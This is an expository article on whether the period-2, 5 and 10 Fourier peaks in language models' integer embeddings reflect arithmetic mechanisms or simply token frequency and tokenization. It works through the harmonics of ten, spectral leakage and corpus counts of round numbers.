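# Are the periodic number representations of language models a product of tokenization and number frequency?

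## The periodic pattern and its rival explanations

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It stores a vector (a list of values) for every piece of text in its vocabulary, and many of these pieces are whole integers such as 7, 42 or 365. When researchers arrange the integers' vectors in counting order, they find that part of the variation repeats every 2 integers, part every 5 and part every 10. This pattern appears in nearly every language model examined, and many researchers have interpreted it as a trace of how models do arithmetic.

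There are more mundane explanations for the periodic pattern. People write 100 far more often than 103. Tokenizers split long numbers into chunks before a model processes them. Numbers that share a last digit may also appear in similar sentences. Any of these could plausibly produce a pattern with a period of ten in the vectors, even in a model that cannot add.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

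A tokenizer, which is a separate program from the model, cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of digits, and the model receives only its index in a fixed vocabulary. A number token is a token that stands for a whole written integer. Tokenizers differ in how many number tokens they have. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports the range of single-token integers for three openly available models: 0 to 361 for GPT-J (counting the form with a space in front), 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 0 to 999 for Llama-3.1-8B. Longer numbers become several tokens. The Llama-3 tokenizer splits them into blocks of three digits, so 365 is one token and 365214 is two.

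The token indices of 137 and 147 do not indicate that both numbers end in the same digit. The two tokens are initially as unrelated as those for "cat" and "Tuesday", so the model has to learn any link between them during training.

The model first looks up each token in a large table. The token's row in this table is its embedding, a vector that often has a thousand or more entries. The entries start out random, and each training step adjusts them slightly towards values that would have improved the prediction. The number embedding e(n) is the row for the number token n. This row is the same wherever the token occurs, so the 14 in a date and the 14 in a sum both start from e(14).

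Context comes in afterwards. The embedding, in some models together with a marker of the token's position, becomes the first hidden state at that place in the text, and every layer of the model then adds two vectors to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small network, the MLP, which works on each position by itself. In symbols, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

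h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

After the last layer, a second table turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction. Some results about periodic numbers concern e(n) and others concern hidden states many layers later, and the two are easy to confuse. A periodic e(n) is a property of the lookup table, before the model has computed anything.

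### The finding of 2024

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined the embeddings of the integers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They chose 520 as the largest integer with its own token, but it is more likely the end of the unbroken run, since by a later count 819 integers below 1,000 have one. They treated each entry of the embedding vector as a signal along the integers, used a Fourier transform to split it into waves of different periods, and combined the strength of each wave across all entries. Random values would give roughly equal strength at every period, but GPT-2-XL's embeddings had outliers at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

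Such an outlier is a Fourier peak, which many papers call a spike. A wave of period 10 takes the same value at 3, 13 and 23, and a wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. A wave of period 2.5 completes four cycles in every ten integers, so it also repeats with the last digit. The embeddings of other pretrained models had similar profiles over the same range of integers.

According to its caption, the plotted profile belongs to a copy of GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues had trained further on addition problems, so the profile alone can't show whether the periodic pattern came from that training or was already there. They also trained the same architecture on the addition problems alone, starting from random values. Its embeddings had no peaks at short periods, and it reached 94.44% accuracy on new problems, compared with 99.74% for the pretrained model. The pattern therefore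 seems to come from pretraining on ordinary text.

A further experiment shows that pretrained number embeddings help with addition, but it does not isolate the waves as the part that helps. GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy when it learned addition from scratch. When it started with a frozen, pretrained embedding table and random values everywhere else, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. But the table carried over everything that pretraining had put into it, including a rough ordering of the numbers by size. In a two-dimensional map of the same kind of embeddings, the numbers grouped by size and by whether they were multiples of ten. The grouping by multiples of ten would also be expected if round numbers were simply more common.

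Zhou and colleagues concluded that language models use these waves to add. In their supporting experiments, the model's accuracy fell when they filtered waves out of its layers.

### The resemblance to networks that add by rotation

The finding drew attention partly because it resembled an earlier one. A year before, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had analyzed small networks that do modular addition. This is the arithmetic of a clock face, in which you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. In the paper's main case that number was 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The main network had a single layer and was trained only on such sums.

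The network solves the task by rotation. Its embedding table places each number a at an angle on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of wa, where w is a whole multiple of 1/113 of a full turn. Suppose the multiple is 14. Each step from one integer to the next then advances the angle by 14/113 of a turn, and 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns. The numbers 120 and 7 land on the same spot, so the remainder takes care of itself. The attention and MLP layers next combine the two inputs through a school identity,

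cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb),

and its counterpart for the sine, which amounts to adding the two angles. The output table then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), and this is largest when c is the correct remainder.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With the multiple 14, for example, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With the multiple 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. The network adds up the scores from five circles, with multiples 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and only the right answer scores high on all five. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network relies on these periodic components. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error rose sharply, and when they deleted everything else, the error fell by 70%.

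Periodic embeddings in large language models seemed to be part of the same arithmetic mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark developed this idea furthest. They describe each number in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B as a point on a helix, with a straight axis for its size and circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the models add by rotating these circles, a procedure they call the "Clock" algorithm after the earlier work on small networks. This arithmetic explanation is still current. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes the 2024 result as the discovery that models place numbers on a wave that encodes their mathematical relations.

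The periods, however, do not match those in language models. The five frequencies in the network for 113 correspond to periods of about 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2 integers, none of which is related to ten. Four more runs of the same set-up with different random seeds produced other frequencies, such as multiples 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one run and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Since 113 is prime, any multiple works, and the random start seems to determine which ones the network uses. Language models, in contrast, have the same periods of 2, 5 and 10, the divisors of ten, even when different organisations built them from different data.

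This mismatch weakens the argument from resemblance but does not refute the arithmetic reading. Tracking the last digit helps a model add numbers in decimal notation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the periods "sensible" because the units digit repeats every ten integers and evenness is useful for many tasks. But in the small networks, every number occurred about equally often and appeared only with other numbers to add, so the periods could only have come from the task. A language model learns its number embeddings from human text, which has its own decimal patterns.

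### Three rival sources

A confound is a cause other than the proposed one that would produce the same observation. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 have three main candidate confounds.

Token frequency is how often a number token occurs in the training text, regardless of context. Writers favour round numbers, so the counts vary periodically with the last digit, and embeddings that encode frequency would vary the same way. Tokenization matters because a model that adds long numbers in blocks of three digits must compute each block modulo 1,000, which favours periods that divide 1,000. Co-occurrence is how often a number token appears near particular words or other numbers. If numbers with the same last digit appear in similar contexts, training will tend to make their embeddings similar, whether or not the model ever does addition.

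These explanations were plausible before anyone tested them on numbers. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that word frequency influences the geometry of embeddings throughout training, but notes that its method cannot separate frequency from some of the other factors it examines. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace regular shapes in embeddings to symmetries in co-occurrence, and find these shapes in large models as well as simple word-embedding models.

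Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Convergent Evolution*, whose authors include all four from the 2024 study. They find the same peaks in models with quite different architectures, in older word embeddings, and even, without any model, in the list of how often each number token occurs in a corpus. They now consider it unreliable to infer modular structure from a Fourier spectrum, and cite their own earlier paper and that of Nanda and colleagues as examples of this inference. The criticism fits Nanda and colleagues less well, because they offered periodicity only as the first, suggestive line of evidence out of four, and their deletions test the mechanism directly.

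The rival sources could all contribute to the pattern, and so could arithmetic. For example, a peak could start as an effect of number frequency and later become useful for addition.

### Origin, readability and use

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions: where the periodic pattern comes from, whether the last digit of a number can be read from its embedding, and whether the model uses the pattern to do arithmetic. Answering one settles little about the others. For example, a list of token counts has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even though it computes nothing, so finding these peaks in a model doesn't show that it uses them for arithmetic.

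The question of origin calls for experiments on the training data: remove one candidate source, train again, and see whether the peaks survive.

Researchers usually test readability with a linear probe. Numbers with the same remainder after division by T form a residue class, so for T = 10 there are ten classes, one for each last digit. The probe gives each class a weight vector and a constant, computes a weighted sum of the entries of e(n) for each class, adds the constant, and picks the class with the highest result. If it picks the right class for numbers that were not in its training set, the embeddings have mod-T separability. Testing on the training numbers would not be enough. The embeddings in the models that Fu and colleagues trained have 1,024 entries and there are only 1,000 number tokens, so a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of its training numbers, including a meaningless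 one. They therefore train the probe on nine tenths of the numbers, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every tenth.

Raw accuracy is awkward to compare across values of T, because guessing gets half the answers right for T = 2 and a tenth of them for T = 10. Cohen's κ corrects for this. With classes of equal size,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

so that 0 means chance and 100% means perfect classification. A probe that names the last digit correctly 55% of the time has κ = (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 50%. The same 55% on even against odd gives a κ of only 10%. Values slightly below zero occur when a probe does a little worse than guessing. For GPT-2, Fu and colleagues report a κ of 99.9% for the last digit and −9.4% for the remainder after division by 7.

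Even a perfect probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe extracts. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months of the year in a circle, which a probe can find. By swapping parts of hidden states between prompts, they found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converting 14 into February. The hidden states that carry this sum have periods of 2, 5 and 10, not the calendar's 12. So the model doesn't use the month circle for the addition, but it does seem to use waves with decimal periods, at least in the hidden states of a middle layer.

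## What a Fourier peak over the integers measures

The mathematics of the Fourier transform limits what we can conclude about a model from a peak at period 2, 5 or 10.

### From a list of values to a spectrum

Pick one entry of the embedding vector, say the seventeenth, and write down its value for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1. The discrete Fourier transform compares this list with waves of different frequencies. The frequency ν is the number of cycles per integer, so the period is 1/ν. For each frequency, you multiply the list term by term with a cosine wave and add up the products, then do the same with a sine wave. If the list rises and falls in step with the wave, the products add up to something large, and otherwise they mostly cancel. Complex numbers combine the two sums into one, and a single formula covers all entries of the vector:

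F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

The sum runs over n from 0 to N − 1, and ν takes the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., (N−1)/N. The power at ν is ‖F(ν)‖², the sum of the squared magnitudes of the entries of F(ν). Fu and colleagues use these definitions with N = 1,000. At frequency 0 the wave is constant, so F(0) depends only on the average embedding.

Half of the spectrum is redundant. *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (2025), which applies the same transform to how surprising each token in a text is, notes that the size at frequency k/N always equals the size at (N−k)/N. On the integers, a wave that advances nine tenths of a turn at each step looks the same as one that goes back a tenth. Plots therefore usually stop at frequency 1/2, and the shortest period they can show is 2.

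### Why one last-digit pattern gives several peaks

Suppose an embedding depended only on the last digit r of the number, so that e(n) = g(r). Every n is 10m + r, and for the numbers 0 to 999 the tens part m runs from 0 to 99. The transform then splits into a product:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · [Σ g(r) · exp(−2πiνr)] · [Σ exp(−2πi·10ν·m)]

The second bracket does not depend on the embeddings. When 10ν is a whole number, each of its hundred terms equals 1, so the bracket equals 100. At every other frequency on the grid, the terms are evenly spaced around a circle and sum to zero. Any function of the last digit therefore has all its power at multiples of 1/10. Apart from frequency 0, there are nine of these, the harmonics of ten, and the mirror symmetry reduces them to five periods: 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2.

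For example, a list that is 1 for every number ending in 7 and 0 for all others has a power of exactly 10 at each of the nine harmonics, so a plot would show five peaks of equal height. There are several peaks because a sharp pattern that repeats every ten integers takes several waves to build, not because the list has anything to do with halves, fifths or a cycle of two and a half integers. Sliding the pattern along the number line shifts the waves without changing their power, so a list that singled out round numbers instead would have the same spectrum.

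The period of 2.5 in GPT-2-XL is therefore the fourth harmonic of ten and needs no separate arithmetic meaning. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model on multiplication instead of addition, its layer outputs had peaks near 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, the full set of harmonics of ten. A somewhat different last-digit pattern would be enough to explain the peak near 3.3, without a reason specific to multiplication.

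The harmonics differ in which digits they separate. The frequencies 2/10 and 4/10 are 1/5 and 2/5 in lowest terms, so the waves of period 5 and 2.5 depend only on the remainder after division by 5. They have the same value at 3 and 8, for example. The wave of period 2 depends only on whether the number is even. Only the waves of period 10 and 3.33 go through all ten digits before they repeat. The harmonic power Φ₁₀ is the total over all nine harmonics, so it includes Φ₂ and Φ₅. Embeddings that encoded only whether a number is even would have a large Φ₁₀ but no peak at period 10.

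### Harmonic power as the spread of class averages

Harmonic power also has an exact meaning in terms of averages. For a period T that divides N, let μ_r be the average embedding of the numbers with remainder r, and let μ be the average of all N embeddings. Two matrices describe how the embeddings vary:

S_B = (1/T) · Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) · Σ_r Σ_{n in class r} (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ

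S_B is the between-class scatter matrix and S_W is the within-class scatter matrix. The trace of a matrix, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Tr(S_B) is the average squared distance from the class averages to the overall average. Tr(S_W) is the average squared distance from the embeddings to their own class average.

Fu and colleagues prove that Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N. The proof starts from the fact that a wave of frequency ℓ/T, with ℓ a whole number, has the same value at n and at n + T. All N/T members of a residue class therefore get the same multiplier, and only their sum counts, which is N/T times their average. This gives

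F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) · Σ_r μ_r · exp(−2πiℓr/T).

At these frequencies the individual embeddings have dropped out, and the transform depends only on the T class averages. The sum on the right is itself a Fourier transform, of a list with just T vectors in it. Such a transform preserves total squared length up to a constant factor, which is T here. If G(ℓ) stands for the sum, then

Σ_ℓ ‖G(ℓ)‖² = T · Σ_r ‖μ_r‖²,

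with ℓ running from 0 to T − 1. The term for ℓ = 0 is T²‖μ‖², and Φ_T leaves it out. Subtracting it gives

T · (Σ_r ‖μ_r‖² − T‖μ‖²) = T · Σ_r ‖μ_r − μ‖² = T² · Tr(S_B).

Finally, the factor (√N/T)² = N/T² turns this into the identity Φ_T = N · Tr(S_B). Lemma 4 in the paper's appendix states the identity correctly, although one line of its proof drops the factor T in front of ‖μ‖². A remark in the main text mistakenly divides by N, giving Φ_T = Tr(S_B)/N.

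A small case confirms the formula. Suppose the embedding of n is just its last digit. The class averages are then 0, 1, ..., 9, and their variance is 8.25. For the integers from 0 to 999, the power at the nine harmonics adds up to 8,250, which is 1,000 times the variance.

The same lemma shows that the total power at the remaining frequencies, divided by N, equals Tr(S_W). A spectrum over the integers is therefore an analysis of variance in another form. For N = 1,000 and T = 10, nine frequencies contain the variation between last digits, and 990 contain the variation among numbers that share a last digit. Dividing the average power at the nine by the average power at the 990 gives the F ratio used to test whether group averages differ.

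So a peak shows only that the class averages differ by more than expected from the background. That difference can account for a small share of the variance. If all nine harmonics stood at 20 times the level of an otherwise flat spectrum, they would look dramatic in a plot but hold about 15% of the variance. Whether a linear probe could recover the last digit also depends on the scatter within each class.

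### Circles, clusters and digits on a line

The relative heights of the peaks do carry some information, because different ways of storing the last digit divide the power differently.

In a circle code, the ten digits sit at equal steps around a circle, with 1 next to 2 and 9 next to 0. Both coordinates are waves of period 10, so all the power is at period 10. A cluster code gives each digit its own direction, at right angles to the others, so 1 is no closer to 2 than to 6. Each harmonic then has the same power. Ten random directions in a thousand-dimensional space would come close to this, because they would be nearly perpendicular. A third code stores the last digit as a quantity from 0 to 9 along a line. This table gives the share of the harmonic power at each period for the three codes.

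| Period | Circle | Ten unrelated clusters | Quantity from 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 22.2% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 22.2% | 17.5% |
| 3.33 | 0% | 22.2% | 9.3% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 22.2% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 11.1% | 3.0% |

In the cluster code, period 2 gets half the share of each other period because its frequency, 1/2, has no mirror image. Its peak is as tall as the others in a plot that stops at frequency 1/2.

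The outliers that Zhou and colleagues name for GPT-2-XL's embeddings, at periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, don't fit any of the three neatly. A single circle would have no peak at 5, 2.5 or 2, and unrelated clusters would have a peak at 3.33 as tall as the others. Some mixture seems more likely, perhaps with extra weight on whether a number is even and on its remainder after division by 5. But an unlabelled period in a plot may still have a modest peak, so this is weak evidence about the exact shape.

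A circular probe can make digits stored as separate clusters look like a circle. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained such probes on hidden states for the numbers up to 2,000. A circular probe is a linear map to a plane, trained to place each digit at its own angle on a circle. It succeeds if the hidden states contain a circle of digits, but it can also succeed if they contain ten unrelated clusters, because a linear map can send ten independent directions to any ten points in the plane. It could place those clusters in a scrambled order, such as 0, 7, 2, 9, equally well. It couldn't do this with a true circle in a single plane, because a linear map can stretch or flip a circle but can't reorder the points on it. A successful circular probe is therefore good evidence that the last digit is present, but much weaker evidence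 that the model stores it as a circle.

### Fourier features and last-digit features

A function of the last digit assigns a value to each of the ten digits, so these functions form a ten-dimensional space. The constant functions account for one dimension, which leaves nine. The harmonics of ten give nine waves: a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 10, 5, 3.33 and 2.5, and only a cosine for period 2, because its sine is zero at every integer. These waves are perpendicular to one another over any ten consecutive integers, so none is a combination of the others, and together they span the nine dimensions.

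A pattern in the last digit is therefore the same thing as a constant plus a sum of these waves, so "Fourier features with the harmonics of ten" and "last-digit features" are two names for one subspace. The first name suggests rotation and trigonometry and the second a lookup by digit, but the spectrum is the same under both. Deleting all nine waves removes everything the class averages contain about the last digit, so a drop in accuracy afterwards doesn't show which description is right. To argue for waves in particular, one would have to show that the model treats some of the nine differently from others or combines them as rotation requires.

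The choice of periods in a fitted model matters for the same reason. In the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 cover five of the nine dimensions and leave out periods 3.33 and 2.5, so their model can represent a circle of digits but not an arbitrary set of ten clusters. The two descriptions are close, and they describe ordinary decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. Strictly speaking, though, a digit that goes from 0 up to 9 and drops back to 0 needs all nine waves, as the last column of the table shows.

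### How the range of numbers smears peaks

The exact statements above assume that the period T divides N. If it doesn't, the frequency 1/T falls between two points of the grid, and its power spreads over the neighbouring frequencies and, more thinly, over all the rest. Engineers call this leakage. Smith, in *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications*, explains that the transform treats the list as if it repeated. If the pattern doesn't join up where the end of the list meets the start, the break adds power across the whole spectrum.

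With 521 numbers, as in GPT-2-XL's range of 0 to 520, a wave of period 10 completes 52.1 cycles. A standard Fourier grid includes only whole numbers of cycles, so the wave misses it by a tenth of a step. The other harmonics complete 104.2, 156.3, 208.4 and 260.5 cycles, so they miss by 0.2 to 0.5 of a step. On this grid, the tallest point of each peak would keep about 97%, 88%, 74%, 57% and 41% of its proper power, in order from period 10 to period 2. The comparison between a circle and a set of clusters depends on these relative heights.

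Zhou and colleagues seem to have avoided most of this smearing. The waves they define in their appendix have periods of 520/k, so periods of 10, 5 and 2 fall exactly on the grid even though the list has 521 entries. The waves are not quite perpendicular, because 0 and 520 are at the same point in every cycle, but one extra entry in 521 should have only a slight effect. If they used the same waves for the embeddings as for the model's outputs, smearing does not explain the profile they found.

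Kantamneni and Tegmark ran into this problem and reported it. They analyzed GPT-J's hidden states after its first layer for 360 numbers instead of 361, because 360 has more divisors. With 360 numbers there was a prominent peak at period 2, but with 361 it was no longer identifiable. An odd count is the worst case for period 2 because the wave's frequency then falls halfway between two grid points, as far from the grid as possible. Smith shows that a wave whose frequency falls between grid points leaks into every frequency of the spectrum. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this sensitivity to the count a limitation of their Fourier analysis, which they regard as preliminary, and base their case for period 2 on their later interventions.

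The standard way to reduce leakage in signal processing is to taper the list smoothly to zero at both ends, but this widens the peaks. With integers, trimming the range to a multiple of the period is simpler. A range of 1,000 suits periods 2, 5 and 10 but not 3 or 7. A wave of period 3 completes 333.3 cycles in that range, and its tallest point keeps only about 68% of its power, so a fair comparison would use 999 numbers for it. If a tokenizer has no single token for some integers and the analyst closes the gaps in the list, each missing integer moves every later number one place forward and interrupts the ten-place cycle of last digits.

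### Trends, jumps and low frequencies

Embeddings also vary with the size of a number, and this trend appears in the spectrum too. In the transform, a steady rise from 0 to 999 is equivalent to one cycle of a repeating sawtooth. About 94% of the sawtooth's power is at the ten lowest frequencies, which have periods from 1,000 down to 100. The power at period 10 is about a ten-thousandth of the power at period 1,000.

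That remainder is still above zero, even though a steady rise has no last-digit pattern. Numbers ending in 0 average 495 and those ending in 9 average 504, so the class averages differ slightly just because 9 is larger than 0. A positive Φ₁₀ therefore means little without a comparison. A trend gives a curve that falls smoothly through frequency 1/10, whereas a last-digit pattern gives a point that stands out from its neighbours. Fu and colleagues divide each spectrum by its median, a sensible background level because a few very strong low frequencies hardly affect it.

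Sudden jumps add low-frequency power as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the direction along which GPT-J's hidden states vary most. The position along this direction rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 99, but over a longer range it breaks sharply at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. A step like this has power at many frequencies, mostly low ones, and could be mistaken for a set of long periods.

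Period 100 is therefore harder to interpret than period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they are cautious about low frequencies, and they include period 100 partly because the number system is decimal. They fitted their helix to the numbers 0 to 99, which cover only one cycle of a period-100 wave. Over one cycle, a sine wave and a straight line have a correlation of −0.78, so a fit can't separate them cleanly. In their results, the fitted directions are close to perpendicular, with the notable exception of those for the line and the period-100 sine. Zhou and colleagues put the boundary between low and high frequencies at a period of 10.4, so all the harmonics of ten count as high and period 100 counts as low.

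### What summing over dimensions hides

A published spectrum usually shows one curve for all the entries of the embedding, and its shape depends on how researchers combine them. At each frequency, Fu and colleagues add up the entries' squared Fourier magnitudes, and Zhou and colleagues take the square root of the same sum. Rotating all the embeddings together changes neither result, so the model's particular coordinates don't matter. Kantamneni and Tegmark average the unsquared magnitudes, which favours waves that many entries share. In GPT-J, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, a wave spread evenly over all of them would score 64 times as high as an equally powerful wave confined to one.

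All three methods discard the directions in which the embeddings vary. Suppose two models store the last digit as the same circle in the same plane, and their embeddings have the same amount of other variation at the same frequencies. In the first model, this other variation lies outside the plane, so numbers with the same last digit form ten tight groups on the circle. In the second, it lies within the plane and spreads the groups until they overlap. The two spectra are identical, with the same peak at period 10, but a linear probe would recover the last digit easily in the first model and could do badly in the second.

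## Round numbers and token frequency

Psychologists and linguists have long documented a preference for numbers that end in 0 or 5. Whether this preference can explain the peaks in the spectrum of a language model's embeddings depends on how strong it is and how it affects the embeddings.

### How often writers use round numbers

*Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words* (Dehaene and Mehler, 1992) compared seven languages and found that frequency falls as numbers get larger, with local rises at reference numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. *On Round Numbers* (Jansen and Pollmann, 2001) found the same dependence on size and roundness in Dutch, English, German and French texts. Jansen and Pollmann attribute the roundness effect to a preference for the base of the number system and for doubling and halving.

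In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) extracted 1.7 million numbers from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection from the late twentieth century. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, while 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. The relative difference is even larger for 1,000, which occurs 6,975 times, compared with 182 for 999 and 54 for 1,001.

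The frequency advantage is much smaller for multiples of five than for multiples of ten. Woodin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the counts of all numbers from 1 to a million, with separate terms for size and for several kinds of roundness. In the fitted model, a multiple of ten that is not round in any other way, such as 810, is about 12 times as frequent as an unround number of similar size. A plain multiple of five, such as 815, is only about 6% more frequent, and the uncertainty range for that effect includes zero.

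Multiples of 5 have a larger frequency advantage among small numbers. In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) used Google's database of scanned books to compare the frequencies of the numbers from 1 to 99 in six languages. After adjusting for the general decline in frequency with size, they found that in English divisibility by 10 adds 1.13 to the logarithm of a number's frequency, divisibility by 5 adds 0.40, by 3 adds 0.13 and by 2 adds 0.12. The increases for 10, 5 and 2 all apply to multiples of ten, which are at least ten times as frequent as their neighbours.

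Most of these counts are of number words such as "twenty-four", whereas number tokens are numerals. The difference seems to matter little here, because the profile was almost the same when Pajot and colleagues counted numerals instead (a correlation of 0.97). Writers in the British corpus spelled out two thirds of the numbers from 1 to 9, but they used numerals for 93% of those from 10 to 999,999.

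Rounding probably explains the excess. People who don't know a quantity exactly, or don't need to be exact, tend to give the nearest ten. Pajot and colleagues compared the phrases "about n" and "exactly n" and found that the relative frequency of multiples of five was about 1.5 times as high after "about" as after "exactly". Numbers just above or below a multiple of ten were more common after "exactly". Rounding also makes the neighbours of round numbers less frequent, which would explain why numbers ending in 1 are rarer than those ending in 2 and, in every language except Italian, rarer than those ending in 3. *Rounding and magnitude*, an analysis of a British and an American corpus, adds that the excess of round numbers grows with magnitude.

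The same preference appears in text used to train language models. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) counted numbers in the first billion words of C4, a corpus of web pages, and selected those at least twice as frequent as each of their four nearest neighbours. Twelve numbers qualified: 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 100. All are multiples of five, and nine are multiples of ten.

Benford's law is less relevant. Under Benford's law, leading digits are more often small than large, and *Benford's Curse* (2025) found a similar skew towards small digits in the training corpus Olmo-Mix-1124. But among three-digit numbers, the leading digit stays the same for a hundred integers at a time, so a preference for small leading digits adds power mostly at long periods and can't explain a pattern that repeats every ten integers.

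### The spectrum of a preference for round numbers

To see how such a preference affects a spectrum, suppose that token frequency is 5 for numbers ending in 0, 3 for those ending in 5, and 1 for all others, in arbitrary units. The 1 shared by every digit affects only the constant part of the transform, so the rest of the spectrum comes from the excess of 4 at digit 0 and 2 at digit 5.

The harmonic with period 10/k multiplies the value at digit r by exp(−2πikr/10) and adds up the ten products. The multiplier is 1 at digit 0. At digit 5 it is (−1)^k, because five integers are k half-cycles of the wave. The sum is therefore

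G(k) = 4 + 2·(−1)^k.

The amplitude is 2 for odd k (periods 10, 3.33 and 2) and 6 for even k (periods 5 and 2.5). Power is the square of amplitude, so the peaks at periods 5 and 2.5 are nine times as high as the other three. The excesses at 0 and 5 reinforce each other in any wave that repeats every five integers and partly cancel in a wave that changes sign after five.

If numbers ending in 0 have an excess frequency of a and those ending in 5 have an excess of b, the amplitude is a + b at periods 5 and 2.5, and the difference between a and b at periods 10, 10/3 and 2. If numbers ending in 5 were as common as those ending in 0, there would be no peak at period 10.

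A preference for even numbers changes only one peak. Adding 0.5 to every even digit raises the amplitude at period 2 from 2 to 4.5, because all five even digits have the same sign there and together contribute 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. In the other harmonics, the five contributions are evenly spaced around a circle and cancel.

Embeddings probably follow the logarithm of token frequency more closely than the frequency itself because of how models make predictions. The English coefficients from Pajot and colleagues are on a logarithmic scale, with a bonus of 1.65 for digit 0, 0.40 for digit 5 and 0.12 for each of 2, 4, 6 and 8. These bonuses give amplitudes of 1.93 at periods 5 and 2.5, 1.13 at periods 10 and 3.33, and 1.73 at period 2. Changing the base of the logarithm only multiplies all the amplitudes by the same factor.

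This table gives the height of each peak as power, with the tallest peak in each column set to 1.

| Period | Circle of digits | Ten unrelated clusters | Excess at 0 and 5 | The same, plus even digits | English log frequencies, 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

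The frequency profiles are weak at period 10, where a circle has its only peak, and strong at periods 5 and 2.5, whereas the clusters' peaks are all equal. The contrast with clusters is less dependable because it exists only if numbers ending in 5 have an excess of their own. If only multiples of ten were popular, b would be zero and all five peaks would be equal, as with clusters. The British coefficients suggest that b is close to zero, since a plain multiple of five gains almost nothing. But nine tenths of the numbers in their range have six digits, so they may understate the popularity of numbers ending in 5 below 1,000.

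Every mixture of bonuses for zeros, fives and even digits gives peaks of the same height at periods 10 and 3.33, so the frequency explanation can be checked against published spectra. Zhou and colleagues name outliers in GPT-2-XL at periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. The strong periods 5 and 2.5 fit a preference for round numbers well, and the outlier at 2 fits if even numbers have a bonus. But an outlier at 10 with none at 3.33 doesn't fit. The shortage of numbers ending in 1 makes the mismatch slightly worse, because it lowers the predicted peak at 10 and raises the one at 3.33.

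The mismatch suggests that something with a period of exactly ten, such as a weak circle of digits, adds to the frequency pattern in GPT-2-XL. But this evidence is weak without the measured height at 3.33, and the plotted model's extra training on addition may have contributed to the mismatch. Fu and colleagues' spectra don't settle the question either, because they report peaks at 2, 5 and 10 but publish the heights only as plots.

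The frequency explanation also predicts a peak at period 3, outside the harmonics of ten, because of the bonus for multiples of three. This peak should have about a twentieth of the power of the one at period 5. Neither group mentions it, but a peak this small could easily be lost in the background.

### How frequency enters an embedding

Token frequency affects the embeddings indirectly, through the number and direction of the updates that each token's row receives during training.

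The clearest case is the output table. Let u(n) be the row for token n in this table. After each prediction, plain gradient descent changes the row by

Δu(n) = η · (y − p) · h,

where h is the final hidden state, p is the probability that the model gave to n, and η is a small step size. The value y is 1 if n really was the next token and 0 otherwise. Each occurrence of n pulls its row towards the hidden state that preceded it. Every other position pushes the row away from the hidden state there, usually only a little because p is small. A common token receives many strong pulls and a rare one receives few.

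The pulls and pushes balance roughly when the model's average probability for n matches how often n occurs. The model computes probabilities by exponentiating the scores and normalizing the results, so the score for n has to include the logarithm of its frequency. The score is the dot product of u(n) and h, so unless the model adds a separate constant to each token's score, it must store this logarithm in u(n), along some direction that many hidden states share.

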